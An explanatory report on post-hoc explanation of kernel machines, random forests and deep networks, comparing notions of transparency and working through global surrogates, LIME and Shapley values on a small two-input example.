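# Post-hoc explanation of kernel machines, random forests and deep networks: is interpretability a property of the model or of the procedure?

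## What are post-hoc explanations, and which models are they applied to?

A machine-learning model is a rule, fitted to past data by a computer, for turning inputs into predictions. A bank may use one to score loan applications, or a hospital to estimate a patient's risk of disease. Post-hoc explanation methods are procedures that people run on a trained model to explain its predictions, without changing the model. For a rejected loan application, one method might give the share of the rejection due to the applicant's debts, while another might give the smallest rise in income that would have reversed it. These methods belong to the field of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), where the standard examples of hard-to-explain models are kernel machines, random forests and deep neural networks.

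### Four things that go by the name “model”

All three families learn from labelled examples, which is called supervised learning. *ML interpretability* (Räz, 2024) describes the steps. One starts with a dataset of pairs, each containing an input x and its recorded output y. One then chooses a kind of model with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and runs a learning algorithm that tunes them until the predictions are close to the recorded outputs, as measured by a loss function. Finally, one tests the model on data from the same source that was not used for tuning. A model that predicts well on this data is said to generalise.

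The word "model" has several meanings in this literature. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023) says it can mean an algorithm, a predictor or a family of predictors, and adopts the last meaning. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026), a review for physicists, defines a model as any fixed function with given parameters, and counts the fitting procedure as part of its specification.

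We distinguish four things. The training procedure is the algorithm that produces a trained model from data. The family is the set of all models that share a general form, such as all decision trees. The representation is the particular form of one trained model, such as a tree with its specific splits or a network with its specific weights. The function is the mapping from inputs to outputs, regardless of how it is written. Two representations can compute the same function, just as 2(x + 1) and 2x + 2 do, even if they come from different families. Below, "model" on its own means a trained model, which is a function together with its representation.

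### How each family produces a prediction

A kernel machine compares a new input with stored training points. The comparison uses a kernel, a function k that takes two inputs and returns a number, which for many kernels works as a score of similarity. Write x for the new input and z₁, …, zₙ for the training points. The prediction, in the form that *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) gives, is

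f(x) = b + a₁k(x, z₁) + a₂k(x, z₂) + … + aₙk(x, zₙ).

The model computes the similarity of x to every training point, multiplies each similarity by that point's weight (positive or negative), and adds the results to a constant b. Training sets the weights, which stay the same for every x. A kernel must also be symmetric and "positive semi-definite", a technical condition that guarantees k equals an inner product of the two inputs after they are mapped into another space.

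The most familiar kernel is the Gaussian or RBF (radial basis function) kernel, k(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖²/2σ²), where ‖x − z‖ is the distance between the points and σ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. With σ = 1, a training point at distance 1 has similarity 0.61, one at distance 2 has 0.14, and one at distance 3 has 0.01. Nearby points therefore dominate the sum, and *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) treats kernel machines as interpretable because these closest samples account for the response.

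The training points appear in the formula because of the representer theorem. As *Kernel methods in machine learning* explains, the solutions to a large class of training problems are weighted sums of kernels centred on the sample points. A support vector machine, the best-known kernel machine for classification, uses the sign of this sum to decide the class. Its training sets many of the weights to exactly zero, which shortens a sum that could otherwise be long. The remaining points are called support vectors, and with a nonlinear kernel the machine has to keep them permanently, as *Generalizing, Decoding, and Optimizing Support Vector Machine Classification* (2018) notes.

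A random forest consists of decision trees. One tree is a sequence of tests, each on a single input ("is income above 30,000?"), and the answers lead to a leaf that holds a constant. In effect the tree cuts the space of inputs into regions and returns the constant of whichever region x falls in. Small trees use few of the available inputs, and large ones tend to fit the noise in their training data. *Classic machine learning methods* (2023) presents the forest as the remedy: grow many trees, each on its own random sample of the training data, so that they do not all make the same mistakes. For m trees t₁, …, tₘ that predict a number, the forest returns the average,

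f(x) = [t₁(x) + … + tₘ(x)] / m.

For a yes/no prediction, the same formula gives the share of trees that output 1, and the forest returns 1 if that share exceeds one half. *To tune or not to tune the number of trees* (2017) describes this rule. Some forests use "soft" voting, which averages the trees' estimated probabilities instead of their 0/1 outputs.

A deep network stacks weighted sums. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds a constant, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear step. The usual choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The next layer does the same to the first layer's outputs. With two such layers,

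h₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), h₂ = ReLU(W₂h₁ + b₂), f(x) = w·h₂ + c,

where W₁, W₂ and w hold the weights and b₁, b₂ and c the constants. Without the ReLU steps the whole stack would collapse into one weighted sum. The arithmetic is elementary, but there is a great deal of it: a single prediction can take millions of multiplications, according to *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning.

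### One function in three forms

Explanation methods can be compared by hand on a small example. The two-condition function takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. For example, a loan might require both a steady income and a clean credit record. The data are ten points, with four at (1,1), four at (0,0), one at (1,0) and one at (0,1).

All three families can express this function. A decision tree can compute it with two splits. It outputs 0 if x₁ = 0; otherwise it checks x₂, and outputs 0 if x₂ = 0 and 1 if not. A network can compute it with a single unit, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). A kernel machine can use one centre, at (1,1), with weight 1, b = 0, and a kernel that equals 1 when all inputs match and 0 otherwise.

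| Input (x₁, x₂) | Data points | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | Network output | Kernel output | Tree output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,0) | 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three models compute the same function in different forms. The tree tests x₁ first, although x₁ matters no more than x₂, since swapping the two inputs never changes the output. A tree that tests x₂ first would compute the same function. The network treats the inputs alike. The kernel machine has no separate term for either input and only compares the pair with a stored case. A plain linear model cannot express the function. To give 0 at (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), its constant and both its weights would have to be 0, and it would then also give 0 at (1,1).

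The three forms are guaranteed to compute the same function only on the four yes/no inputs. At (0.9, 0.9), the network gives 0.8, the kernel machine gives 0, and the tree gives 1 if its splits are at 0.5. No such input occurs in the data, but some explanation methods evaluate a model at points between or beyond the inputs it will receive in practice, and for those methods the three forms are not interchangeable.

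The two inputs are also correlated in the ten data points, agreeing in eight of them. Overall, x₂ is 1 in half of the points, but it is 1 in four of the five points where x₁ is 1. Many explanation methods hold one input fixed and substitute values for the other, so their results can depend on whether the substituted values preserve this correlation.

The function a forest computes can depend on a detail of its representation, such as whether it averages its trees' outputs or takes a majority vote. Suppose each tree is trained on ten random draws, with replacement, from these ten points. About 35% of such samples miss the lone (1,0) point. In those samples x₁ alone separates the 1s from the 0s, so the tree usually makes one split on x₁, stops, and wrongly outputs 1 at (1,0). If the sample also lacks (0,1), the tree may split on x₂ instead and get (1,0) right, so roughly three trees in ten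 are wrong there. A large forest that takes a majority vote still returns 0 at (1,0) and computes the two-condition function exactly. A forest that averages the same trees returns about 0.3 there.

### The vocabulary of explanation methods

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), an early critique of how the field used its terms, separated two aims that had both been called interpretability. Transparency concerns how a model works. A post-hoc explanation supplies other useful information and need not reveal the mechanism. Lipton compares this to people, who can give reasons for a decision even though the process that produces the reasons may be distinct from the one that produced the decision.

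The usual alternative to post-hoc explanation is interpretability by design, where the training algorithm searches only among models whose form people consider understandable, such as short trees. The two approaches differ in when and how people come to understand a model, but both can apply to the same model. *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods* points out that post-hoc methods can also be run on a decision tree. The two approaches can also overlap. *Methods Overview* shows that, in a linear regression, multiplying each input by its coefficient and subtracting the average of that product over the data gives Shapley values, an attribution that usually counts as post-hoc.

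A local explanation concerns one prediction, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. In the two-condition example, a local explanation at (1,1) could be that changing either input to 0 flips the output. At (0,0), it could be that changing either input alone leaves the output the same. Both explanations are true of the same function, but neither describes its behaviour on all inputs.

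Model-agnostic methods use only a model's inputs and outputs. Permutation feature importance, a simple global method, shuffles the values of one input across the data and measures how much the model's error grows. The two-condition function makes no errors on its ten points. Shuffling x₁ raises the expected error rate to 25%, and by symmetry so does shuffling x₂. These figures are the same for the tree, the network and the kernel machine, since the calculation doesn't depend on their internal structure. Model-specific methods do use that structure. Gini importance, for example, credits each input with the reduction in Gini impurity from the splits on it in a tree or forest, so it has no meaning for a kernel machine, and the order of the splits can affect it.

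Explanations also differ in form. A feature attribution assigns each input feature a number for its share in a prediction. A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to imitate the original, either everywhere or near one input. A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would alter the output. An explanation by example consists of similar or influential training cases.

Convention largely determines which models are given post-hoc explanations. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey for practitioners, marks post-hoc explanation as "not needed" for linear models, decision trees, nearest-neighbour methods and several others, and reserves it for tree ensembles, support vector machines and multi-layer neural networks. Some of these placements are debatable. For example, a nearest-neighbour method and a support vector machine with an RBF kernel both predict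 from similarity to stored cases, but the survey reserves post-hoc explanation for the support vector machine. Gambhir and colleagues put tree ensembles on the more interpretable side of their own ranking, but warn readers not to treat the ranking as definitive.

### What “interpretable” and “explainable” mean

"Interpretability" and "explainability" also lack agreed definitions. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three positions in the literature: explainability presupposes interpretability, interpretability presupposes explainability, or the two are synonyms. Most of the people in industry and academia questioned for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) agreed that the field needs common definitions. An appendix by Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus (2026), in *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning*, collects competing definitions, which conflict on whether interpretability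 is a property of the model. In one entry, Berente and colleagues write that interpretability "highlights the interpreter, not the algorithm", and assign explainability to the algorithm. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (2022) instead defines interpretability as a passive property of the model.

Such a definition would assume an answer to whether interpretability belongs to the model or the procedure. This report therefore uses "interpretability" to mean the degree to which a person can come to understand a model's behaviour by any means, and leaves open what determines that degree. An "inherently interpretable" model is one that people say they can understand from its own form. An "explanation" is the output of an explanation procedure, and a model is "explainable" if some procedure can produce a faithful explanation of it.

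That leaves three possible answers. Interpretability may be a property of the model, either of its function or of its representation, so that a two-split tree is interpretable and a network with a million weights is not, regardless of who is looking. It may be a property of the explanation procedure, so that a good enough method could make a model from any family interpretable. Or it may be a relation, so that a model, with or without a procedure, is interpretable only to a particular person with a particular question about it.

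## What does “black box” mean for each model family?

A black box is a device that people can use without knowing how it works inside. Researchers apply the label to kernel machines, random forests and deep networks for different reasons, some of which have little to do with the model. Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that "opacity" can refer to a property of an AI system or to the situation of the people trying to understand it.

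### Four reasons for the label

In the simplest sense, a model is a black box when people cannot inspect it. This can be true of any model, because its owner may keep it secret or let outsiders only submit inputs and see outputs. FICO, the US credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. Lipton notes that FICO cites interpretability as a reason for this choice, but that interpretability does not help an applicant who never sees the weights.

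The other three reasons survive full disclosure. A model may have too many parts for anyone to follow. Its parts may mean nothing to a human reader, however few there are. Or its training may be unpredictable, so that nobody can say beforehand which model will come out of it. (Complexity theory adds another sense, in which a computer would take too long to answer a question about the model.)

Lipton's three levels of transparency concern a model's size, the meaning of its parts and how it is trained. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation behind a prediction. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a node in a tree picks out all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the learning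 algorithm well enough to prove, for example, that training will converge to a unique solution.

Jenna Burrell, who studies technology and society, identified three causes of opacity in 2016. The first is deliberate concealment by companies and states. The second is that most people can't read code. The third is a mismatch between the high-dimensional optimisation used in machine learning and the way people reason. Only the third could distinguish a deep network from a short decision tree, and it combines two properties that Lipton treats separately, the number of a model's parts and what those parts mean.

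In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what a person knows about a computer system. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on particular hardware and data. Someone can have any one of these without the others. For example, a defendant could study every line of a program that predicts reoffending and still miss that its data on prior arrests reflect racially skewed policing.

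Creel also objects to at least one reading of Lipton's simulatability. Working through one prediction may reveal little about the rest of the model, since the easiest path to follow might be the one that immediately returns an error message. To understand the whole model, a person needs to know its parts and how they interact.

### Kernel machines

For a kernel machine, a lot depends on the kernel. A linear kernel multiplies two inputs feature by feature and adds the results, so k(x, z) = x₁z₁ + x₂z₂. Take the linear support vector machine that separates the two-condition data with the widest possible margin. Its support vectors lie at (1,1), with total weight 4, and at (1,0) and (0,1), with weight −2 each, and its constant is −3. Therefore

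f(x) = 4(x₁ + x₂) − 2x₁ − 2x₂ − 3 = 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 3.

This is positive only at (1,1), and the machine uses only the sign. The stored cases have merged into one weight per input, so nobody needs to look at them again.

With an RBF kernel the cases don't merge. Setting σ = 1 and choosing the weights so that the kernel machine reproduces the two-condition function exactly on its four inputs gives, with rounded weights,

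f(x) = 2.50k(x, (1,1)) − 1.52k(x, (1,0)) − 1.52k(x, (0,1)) + 0.92k(x, (0,0)).

Each term corresponds to an identifiable case, unlike most weights in a network. But no term corresponds to x₁ or to x₂, and the weights are hard to interpret even as statements about cases. The case (0,0) has a positive weight, although the correct output there is 0, because the weight has to cancel the negative contributions from (1,0) and (0,1). A support vector machine avoids this because it gives every case a weight whose sign matches its class, but the size of each weight still depends on the other cases.

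Training a support vector machine is a convex problem, so the algorithm cannot get stuck in an inferior local solution. If the data, kernel and other settings are fixed, correct training runs produce essentially the same function, whether the kernel is linear or RBF.

### Forests and networks

Anyone who can read a decision tree can read every tree in a random forest, but the forest is harder to understand because it combines the votes of all its trees. With 500 trees of depth ten, one prediction takes up to 5,000 tests and a count of the votes. A person could do this by hand in a day or so and still not understand the overall rule that the trees form together.

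Single trees may reveal little about the forest trained on random draws from the two-condition data. About six in ten of its trees test only one input, because their samples lack (1,0), (0,1) or both. Each of these trees gets at least one combination of inputs wrong, so a person who picked one tree to read would more likely than not learn the wrong rule. The majority vote of a large forest is still right for every combination, because only a minority of trees are wrong on any one of them.

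In a network, access to the weights is no obstacle for whoever holds the file. The single unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is easy to understand, but another small network computes the same function on the four inputs:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Here x₂ has just one weight, −1, which suggests that raising x₂ lowers the output, but it never does, because the network subtracts the unit that contains this weight. A reader can work out that ReLU(x₁ − x₂) equals 1 only where x₁ is true and x₂ is false, and that subtracting it removes that case. The meaning depends on how the weights are arranged, and nobody can find it by inspection in a network with thousands of them. Creel concludes that such a network lacks functional transparency. In a smaller network, a person can trace every neuron's response, and in that sense knows how the code carries out the algorithm, but still does not know why the network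 succeeds or how much each neuron contributed.

The table gives one example from each family. It leaves out secrecy, which can affect any of them.

| Model | Work for one prediction | What the parts mean | What training leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine, 20 inputs | 20 multiplications | One weight per input | Essentially one function |
| RBF support vector machine, 500 support vectors | 500 similarities | Each term refers to a training case, none to a single input | Essentially one function |
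| Forest, 500 trees of depth 10 | Up to 5,000 tests and a vote | Every test is readable, the combined vote is not | Different trees on each run, but similar predictions |
| Network, 20 inputs and two layers of 100 units | 12,100 multiplications | Single weights mean little | Different weights on each run |

Linear and RBF support vector machines differ only in what their parts mean and how much work they take. An RBF machine could have fewer support vectors than a linear model has inputs, so the model family doesn't determine which takes more work.

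### Large linear models, deep trees and tiny networks

*Towards Explainability of Machine Learning Models in Insurance Pricing* (2020) points out that people who call linear models or decision trees interpretable implicitly assume that the model has only a few predictors. If each multiplication and addition takes ten seconds, a person would need about 28 hours to compute one prediction from a linear model with 10,000 features, so the model is not simulatable. But if the features are word counts and a message contains only 50 different words, all but 50 of the terms are zero and the calculation takes about eight minutes. A person can then easily check a prediction without understanding the model as a whole.

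The weights are readable only in a qualified sense. In Lipton's example, the coefficient linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Training can become opaque too. With fewer than 10,000 training points, ordinary least squares has infinitely many solutions that fit the data equally well, unless a penalty on the weights singles one out. *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates* (2023) rejects the idea that linear models are always interpretable and attributes it to a habit of equating interpretability with simple computation.

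A tree of depth 30 can have 2³⁰ leaves, which is over a billion, although every prediction takes at most 30 tests. For this reason, Lipton suggests two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation behind a prediction. A tree this large fails the first and arguably passes the second. Researchers who want the stricter, size-based version have to enforce it, as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) does by limiting the depth of its trees.

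By contrast, the one-unit network for the two-condition function is tiny and simulatable, and each of its numbers has a plain meaning: two inputs count equally, and one alone isn't enough. But small size does not make training predictable. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) reports training a small network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, each time from different random starting weights. He got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error, each giving a different picture of the data. With trees, he could also get a quite different model with almost the same error by removing a random 2–3% of the training data. A short tree may therefore be the most readable model in this group and still be one of many similarly accurate trees that would read differently.

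### Why simple models count as interpretable

If size matters this much, the names "linear model" and "tree" don't explain these models' reputation for interpretability. Räz looks for an explanation in what he calls functional interpretability. This is how well a person grasps the whole function a model computes, for example by anticipating how its output changes with its inputs.

Räz finds that people understand linear models and trees in quite different ways. In a linear model, each input has its own weight, the contributions add up, and the same change in an input has the same effect everywhere. With a tree, you can't infer the output in one region from the output in another. People understand it from the top down, through a diagram that describes every region as a short series of yes/no answers. Räz can't find a mathematical property that explains both cases. Small trees are not, in general,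 linear, continuous or monotone, and the only functions that belong to both families are constants.

Generalised additive models (GAMs) extend the linear route. They replace each weight with a curve,

f(x) = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

so that a person can plot and study the curves one at a time. The price is that inputs cannot interact. No additive model can express the two-condition function, since raising x₁ from 0 to 1 changes the output by 1 if x₂ = 1 and by nothing if x₂ = 0. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) accordingly describes the interpretability of these models as coming at a cost in performance wherever complex interactions dominate the data. One remedy is the GA²M, described in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025), which adds terms for pairs of inputs. That handles the two-condition function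 easily. With 20 inputs, though, there are 190 possible pairs to look at, and with 100 inputs there are 4,950.

Räz's remaining case, multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), uses the same building block as most deep networks. MARS adds and multiplies pieces such as ReLU(x₁ − t) and ReLU(t − x₁), where t is a value from the data. For example, the product ReLU(x₁) · ReLU(x₂) computes the two-condition function on its four inputs. Each piece involves only one input, so analysts can sort the finished formula into terms for single inputs, terms for pairs, and so on, and plot the simpler ones. A network feeds mixtures of inputs into further mixtures, so nobody can sort it this way.

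Räz treats interpretability as a matter of degree. It falls as the number of inputs rises, the model gets larger, the curves for single inputs become more irregular, and interactions involve more inputs or become more complex. These four dimensions don't add up to one score. For example, a small tree can involve interactions among many inputs and still be easy to grasp, because the interactions are just sequences of yes/no decisions. Räz puts deep networks at the least interpretable end of all four dimensions, which is fair for the networks people usually deploy but not for the one-unit network.

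Räz's analysis also bears on whether interpretability belongs to the function or to its representation. He concludes that people understand functions largely through the form in which they are written. The two-condition function supports this, since it is obvious in a two-split tree but hard to see in the four-term RBF sum.

### How researchers have sorted the families

In a 2001 paper, Breiman, who helped to develop decision trees and introduced random forests, graded both methods. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because he considered untangling the vote of 100 trees a Herculean task. On a dataset of letters, the error rate fell from 12.4% for a single tree to 3.4% for a forest. The paper mostly uses "black box" to refer to nature, whose unknown workings turn inputs into the outputs that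 a statistician observes.

Breiman's evidence for the A+ is an anecdote. He had grown a large tree to study delays in Colorado's criminal courts, and he showed it to the state's judges. One split identified District N as slow, and Breiman heard one judge say afterwards that he had known those people were dragging their feet. The judge had understood one split of a large tree, which in Lipton's terms is evidence that the tree is decomposable but leaves open whether it is simulatable. Not everyone agrees with Breiman's grade. A 2020 post on the blog *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice* rereads his paper and classes trees, forests and deep learning as uninterpretable.

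Later surveys put such judgements into tables. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, lists linear and logistic regression, decision trees, nearest neighbours, rule-based learners, GAMs and Bayesian models as transparent. It describes how each of these models, as it grows, loses first simulatability and then decomposability, leaving only algorithmic transparency. It classifies tree ensembles, support vector machines and neural networks as failing at all three levels regardless of size.

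This treats the two groups unequally. A huge linear model still counts as transparent, but a small network does not, even though the survey's text counts a single perceptron, the simplest neural network, as simulatable. The table also doesn't separate linear support vector machines from RBF ones, although the survey describes drug discovery researchers who coloured a molecule's atoms according to the weights of a linear one. The survey also says that non-experts may need post-hoc help even with linear regression, because explainability depends on the audience.

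Other surveys classify these models differently. *Explainable AI* (2021) lists support vector machines as transparent, and *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (2023) lists random forests as inherently interpretable. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) warned against such general classifications, arguing that one cannot say that linear regressions and trees are always simulatable and neural networks never are.

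Some of the confusion comes from a change in the meaning of "algorithmic transparency". Lipton meant an understanding of training, and *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) keeps that meaning. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define it as understanding how a model gets from input to output, but illustrate it with facts about training. They also treat the levels as nested, so that every simulatable model is algorithmically transparent. That is false under Lipton's definition, as Breiman's unstable trees show. A tree can be short enough to work through by hand even though a slight change in the data would have produced a different one. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* gives nearest neighbours as an example of the newer meaning, because it is clear that the model finds the most similar stored case and copies its class. An RBF support vector machine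 should also meet that standard, and arguably so should a deep network, since anyone with the weights can write down every step from input to output.

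## How can one method explain any model?

Model-agnostic methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, so the same software works on kernel machines, random forests and deep networks. The methods differ in which inputs they try and what they calculate from the outputs.

### Global surrogates

A global surrogate is a simple model, such as a small decision tree, fitted to another model's outputs rather than to the outputs recorded in the data. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996) introduced an early method for building one, TREPAN, which extracts a tree from a neural network.

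TREPAN first replaces the labels of the training examples with the network's outputs. It then grows the tree one split at a time, choosing the leaf where a split could most improve fidelity, the share of inputs on which the tree and the network agree. Ordinary tree algorithms run short of data as they go deeper, because each split divides up the remaining examples. TREPAN avoids this by generating as many new inputs as it needs for a leaf, drawing each feature separately from its distribution in the training data, and labelling them with the network. Its splits can also combine conditions, such as "at least two of these three".

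The extra inputs would help on the two-condition data, where a random sample often misses the only (1,0) point. When TREPAN draws x₁ and x₂ separately, about a quarter of its inputs are (1,0). A single split that requires both conditions then reproduces the function exactly.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four datasets, including heart disease and congressional voting, limiting each tree to 15 splits. The trees' predictions matched those of their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. The trees were also more accurate than those grown directly from the data by two standard algorithms, though less accurate than the networks. The claim that people can understand the trees is weaker, since it rests on counting splits and symbols.

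An explanation can also have high fidelity and still leave out something important. A tree that outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1 ignores x₂ entirely, yet it agrees with the two-condition function on nine of the ten data points, so its fidelity is 90%. On an even mix of the four possible inputs, its fidelity is only 75%.

Craven and Shavlik pointed out that TREPAN would work on other opaque models. *Comprehensible credit scoring models using rule extraction from support vector machines* (2007) applied TREPAN and other techniques to support vector machines, and found that the extracted rules lost only a small percentage in performance. One motive was credit scoring, where regulators recommend models that people can understand.

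In their overview, *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, Martens, Huysmans and colleagues call a method "pedagogical" if it needs only inputs and outputs, and "decompositional" if it uses the model's internal structure. One decompositional method draws boxes around clusters of training cases, using support vectors as corners, and turns each box into a rule. Another, by Martens, Baesens and Van Gestel (2009), generates extra data near the support vectors, because these usually lie close to the boundary between the classes. Such methods can exploit features specific to one model family, but they don't transfer to other families, and one of them works only for linear support vector machines.

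The overview also includes a rule set that imitates a support vector machine trained on German credit data. One rule classifies certain applicants as bad risks because they have repaid all their earlier loans on time or have never had one. A reader can't tell from the rule alone whether the support vector machine treats these people that way or the rule imitates it badly.

### LIME

A model that is too complicated to approximate with one small tree may still behave simply around a single input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) on this idea. To explain one prediction, LIME splits the input into components a person can recognise, such as the words in a message or the patches of an image. It creates thousands of altered copies by deleting random words or greying out random patches, and runs the model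 on each. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and presents the coefficients as the explanation.

Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g),

where the sum runs over the altered copies z, and z′ lists which components each copy keeps. The term Ω(g) penalises complexity, in practice by allowing at most K components. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original input and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls. (This kernel belongs to the explanation method, and LIME uses it even if the model isn't a kernel machine.)

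Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to models from all three families. Explaining a prediction took under three seconds on a laptop for a 1,000-tree forest and about ten minutes for an image network. One of the models was a support vector machine with an RBF kernel that classified newsgroup messages as "Christianity" or "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one message gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation thus revealed a flaw that the accuracy figure had hidden, without anyone having to examine the support vectors.

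On the two-condition function there are only four possible inputs, so LIME can use each of them once instead of sampling. Take the prediction at (1,1) with σ = 1. The original has weight 1, its neighbours (1,0) and (0,1) have weight 0.37, and (0,0) has weight 0.14. The best linear fit is

g(x) = 0.73x₁ + 0.73x₂ − 0.53.

With σ = 0.5 both coefficients are 0.98, and with σ = 2 they are 0.56. In general they equal 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)), so an analyst can get any value between 0.5 and 1 by changing the kernel width. The model does not determine which width is right. In larger problems LIME also has to sample its altered copies at random, so two runs can differ, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking the uncertainty in fitting these explanations.

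Ribeiro and colleagues name two further limits. First, the components may be unable to express what the model responds to. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of image patches will explain why. Second, if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation there.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. In machine learning, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's prediction for an input and its average output. Suppose someone learns the input's features one at a time, in random order. Each new feature changes the output they should expect, and a feature's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders.

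The calculation needs a value function v(S), which gives the expected output when only the features in the set S are known. For n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features there are only two orders, so

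φ₁ = ½[v(1) − v(none)] + ½[v(1,2) − v(2)].

In the two-condition example, the average output over the ten data points is 0.4, so v(none) = 0.4. At the input (1,1), suppose first that only x₁ is known. If x₂ takes its usual values, it is 1 half the time, so v(1) = 0.5, and by symmetry v(2) = 0.5. With both known, the output is 1. Therefore

φ₁ = ½(0.5 − 0.4) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.3,

and φ₂ is also 0.3. Together they account for the full distance from 0.4 to 1. The tree, the network and the kernel machine all get these values, because the calculation runs them only on the four yes/no inputs, where their outputs are the same.

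Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named such attributions SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and proved that only Shapley values divide a prediction additively while meeting three requirements. The attributions must add up to the prediction (local accuracy). A feature missing from the input must get zero (missingness). If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, that feature's attribution must not fall (consistency). LIME's usual settings do not guarantee all three. For example, with σ = 1, its fit at (1,1) gives 0.93 instead of 1.

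However, the theorem guarantees unique Shapley values only for a given value function. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) stresses that the same prediction has many different Shapley values, because researchers make different choices about how to use the model and the data.

### Two ways to leave a feature out

Most models can't run with a feature missing, so a value function has to fill the gap somehow. The interventional value function fixes the known features and draws the others from the data as if they were unrelated:

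v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest) over the data,

where x_S are the known values and X_rest are values of the remaining features taken from data points. The observational value function averages only over data points that match the known values:

v(S) = average of f(X) over data points with X_S = x_S.

The two agree when the features are independent, but x₁ and x₂ are correlated in the ten data points. Consider the input (1,0), where the output is 0. The interventional v(1) is 0.5, as before. The observational v(1) is 0.8, because x₂ is 1 in four of the five points where x₁ is 1. Knowing only that x₂ = 0 settles the output under either method, so v(2) = 0. The results are

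- interventional: φ₁ = ½(0.5 − 0.4) + ½(0 − 0) = 0.05 and φ₂ = ½(0 − 0.4) + ½(0 − 0.5) = −0.45
- observational: φ₁ = ½(0.8 − 0.4) + ½(0 − 0) = 0.2 and φ₂ = ½(0 − 0.4) + ½(0 − 0.8) = −0.6

Each pair adds up to −0.4, the gap between the average and the prediction. In the loan version of the example, the applicant has a steady income but a bad credit record. Income's positive contribution is four times as large in the observational pair as in the other pair, because people with a steady income in these data usually have a clean record, so the income counts as evidence of one.

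In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that the observational version is a mistake. In their example, the model returns x₁, and the data contain a second feature that always equals x₁. At (1,1), observational Shapley values give the unused feature 0.25, since knowing it reveals x₁, while interventional values give it zero. Janzing and colleagues treat a program's inputs as causes of its output, so to find out what one input does, one should set it without changing the others, even if they are correlated in the data. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the observational version and used the interventional one only as an approximation that is easier to compute, so this argument favours their approximation over their definition.

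Critics object that the interventional version runs the model on combinations of features that may never occur, such as the input (1,0) in Janzing and colleagues' example, where the two features are always equal. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that neither version is right in general, and that the choice depends on whether one wants attributions that are true to the model or to the data. That seems correct, since a bank auditing its program wants to know which inputs the program uses, whereas a researcher studying patients may care more about how each measurement relates to the outcome. In practice most people use the interventional version, which *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the most common value function.

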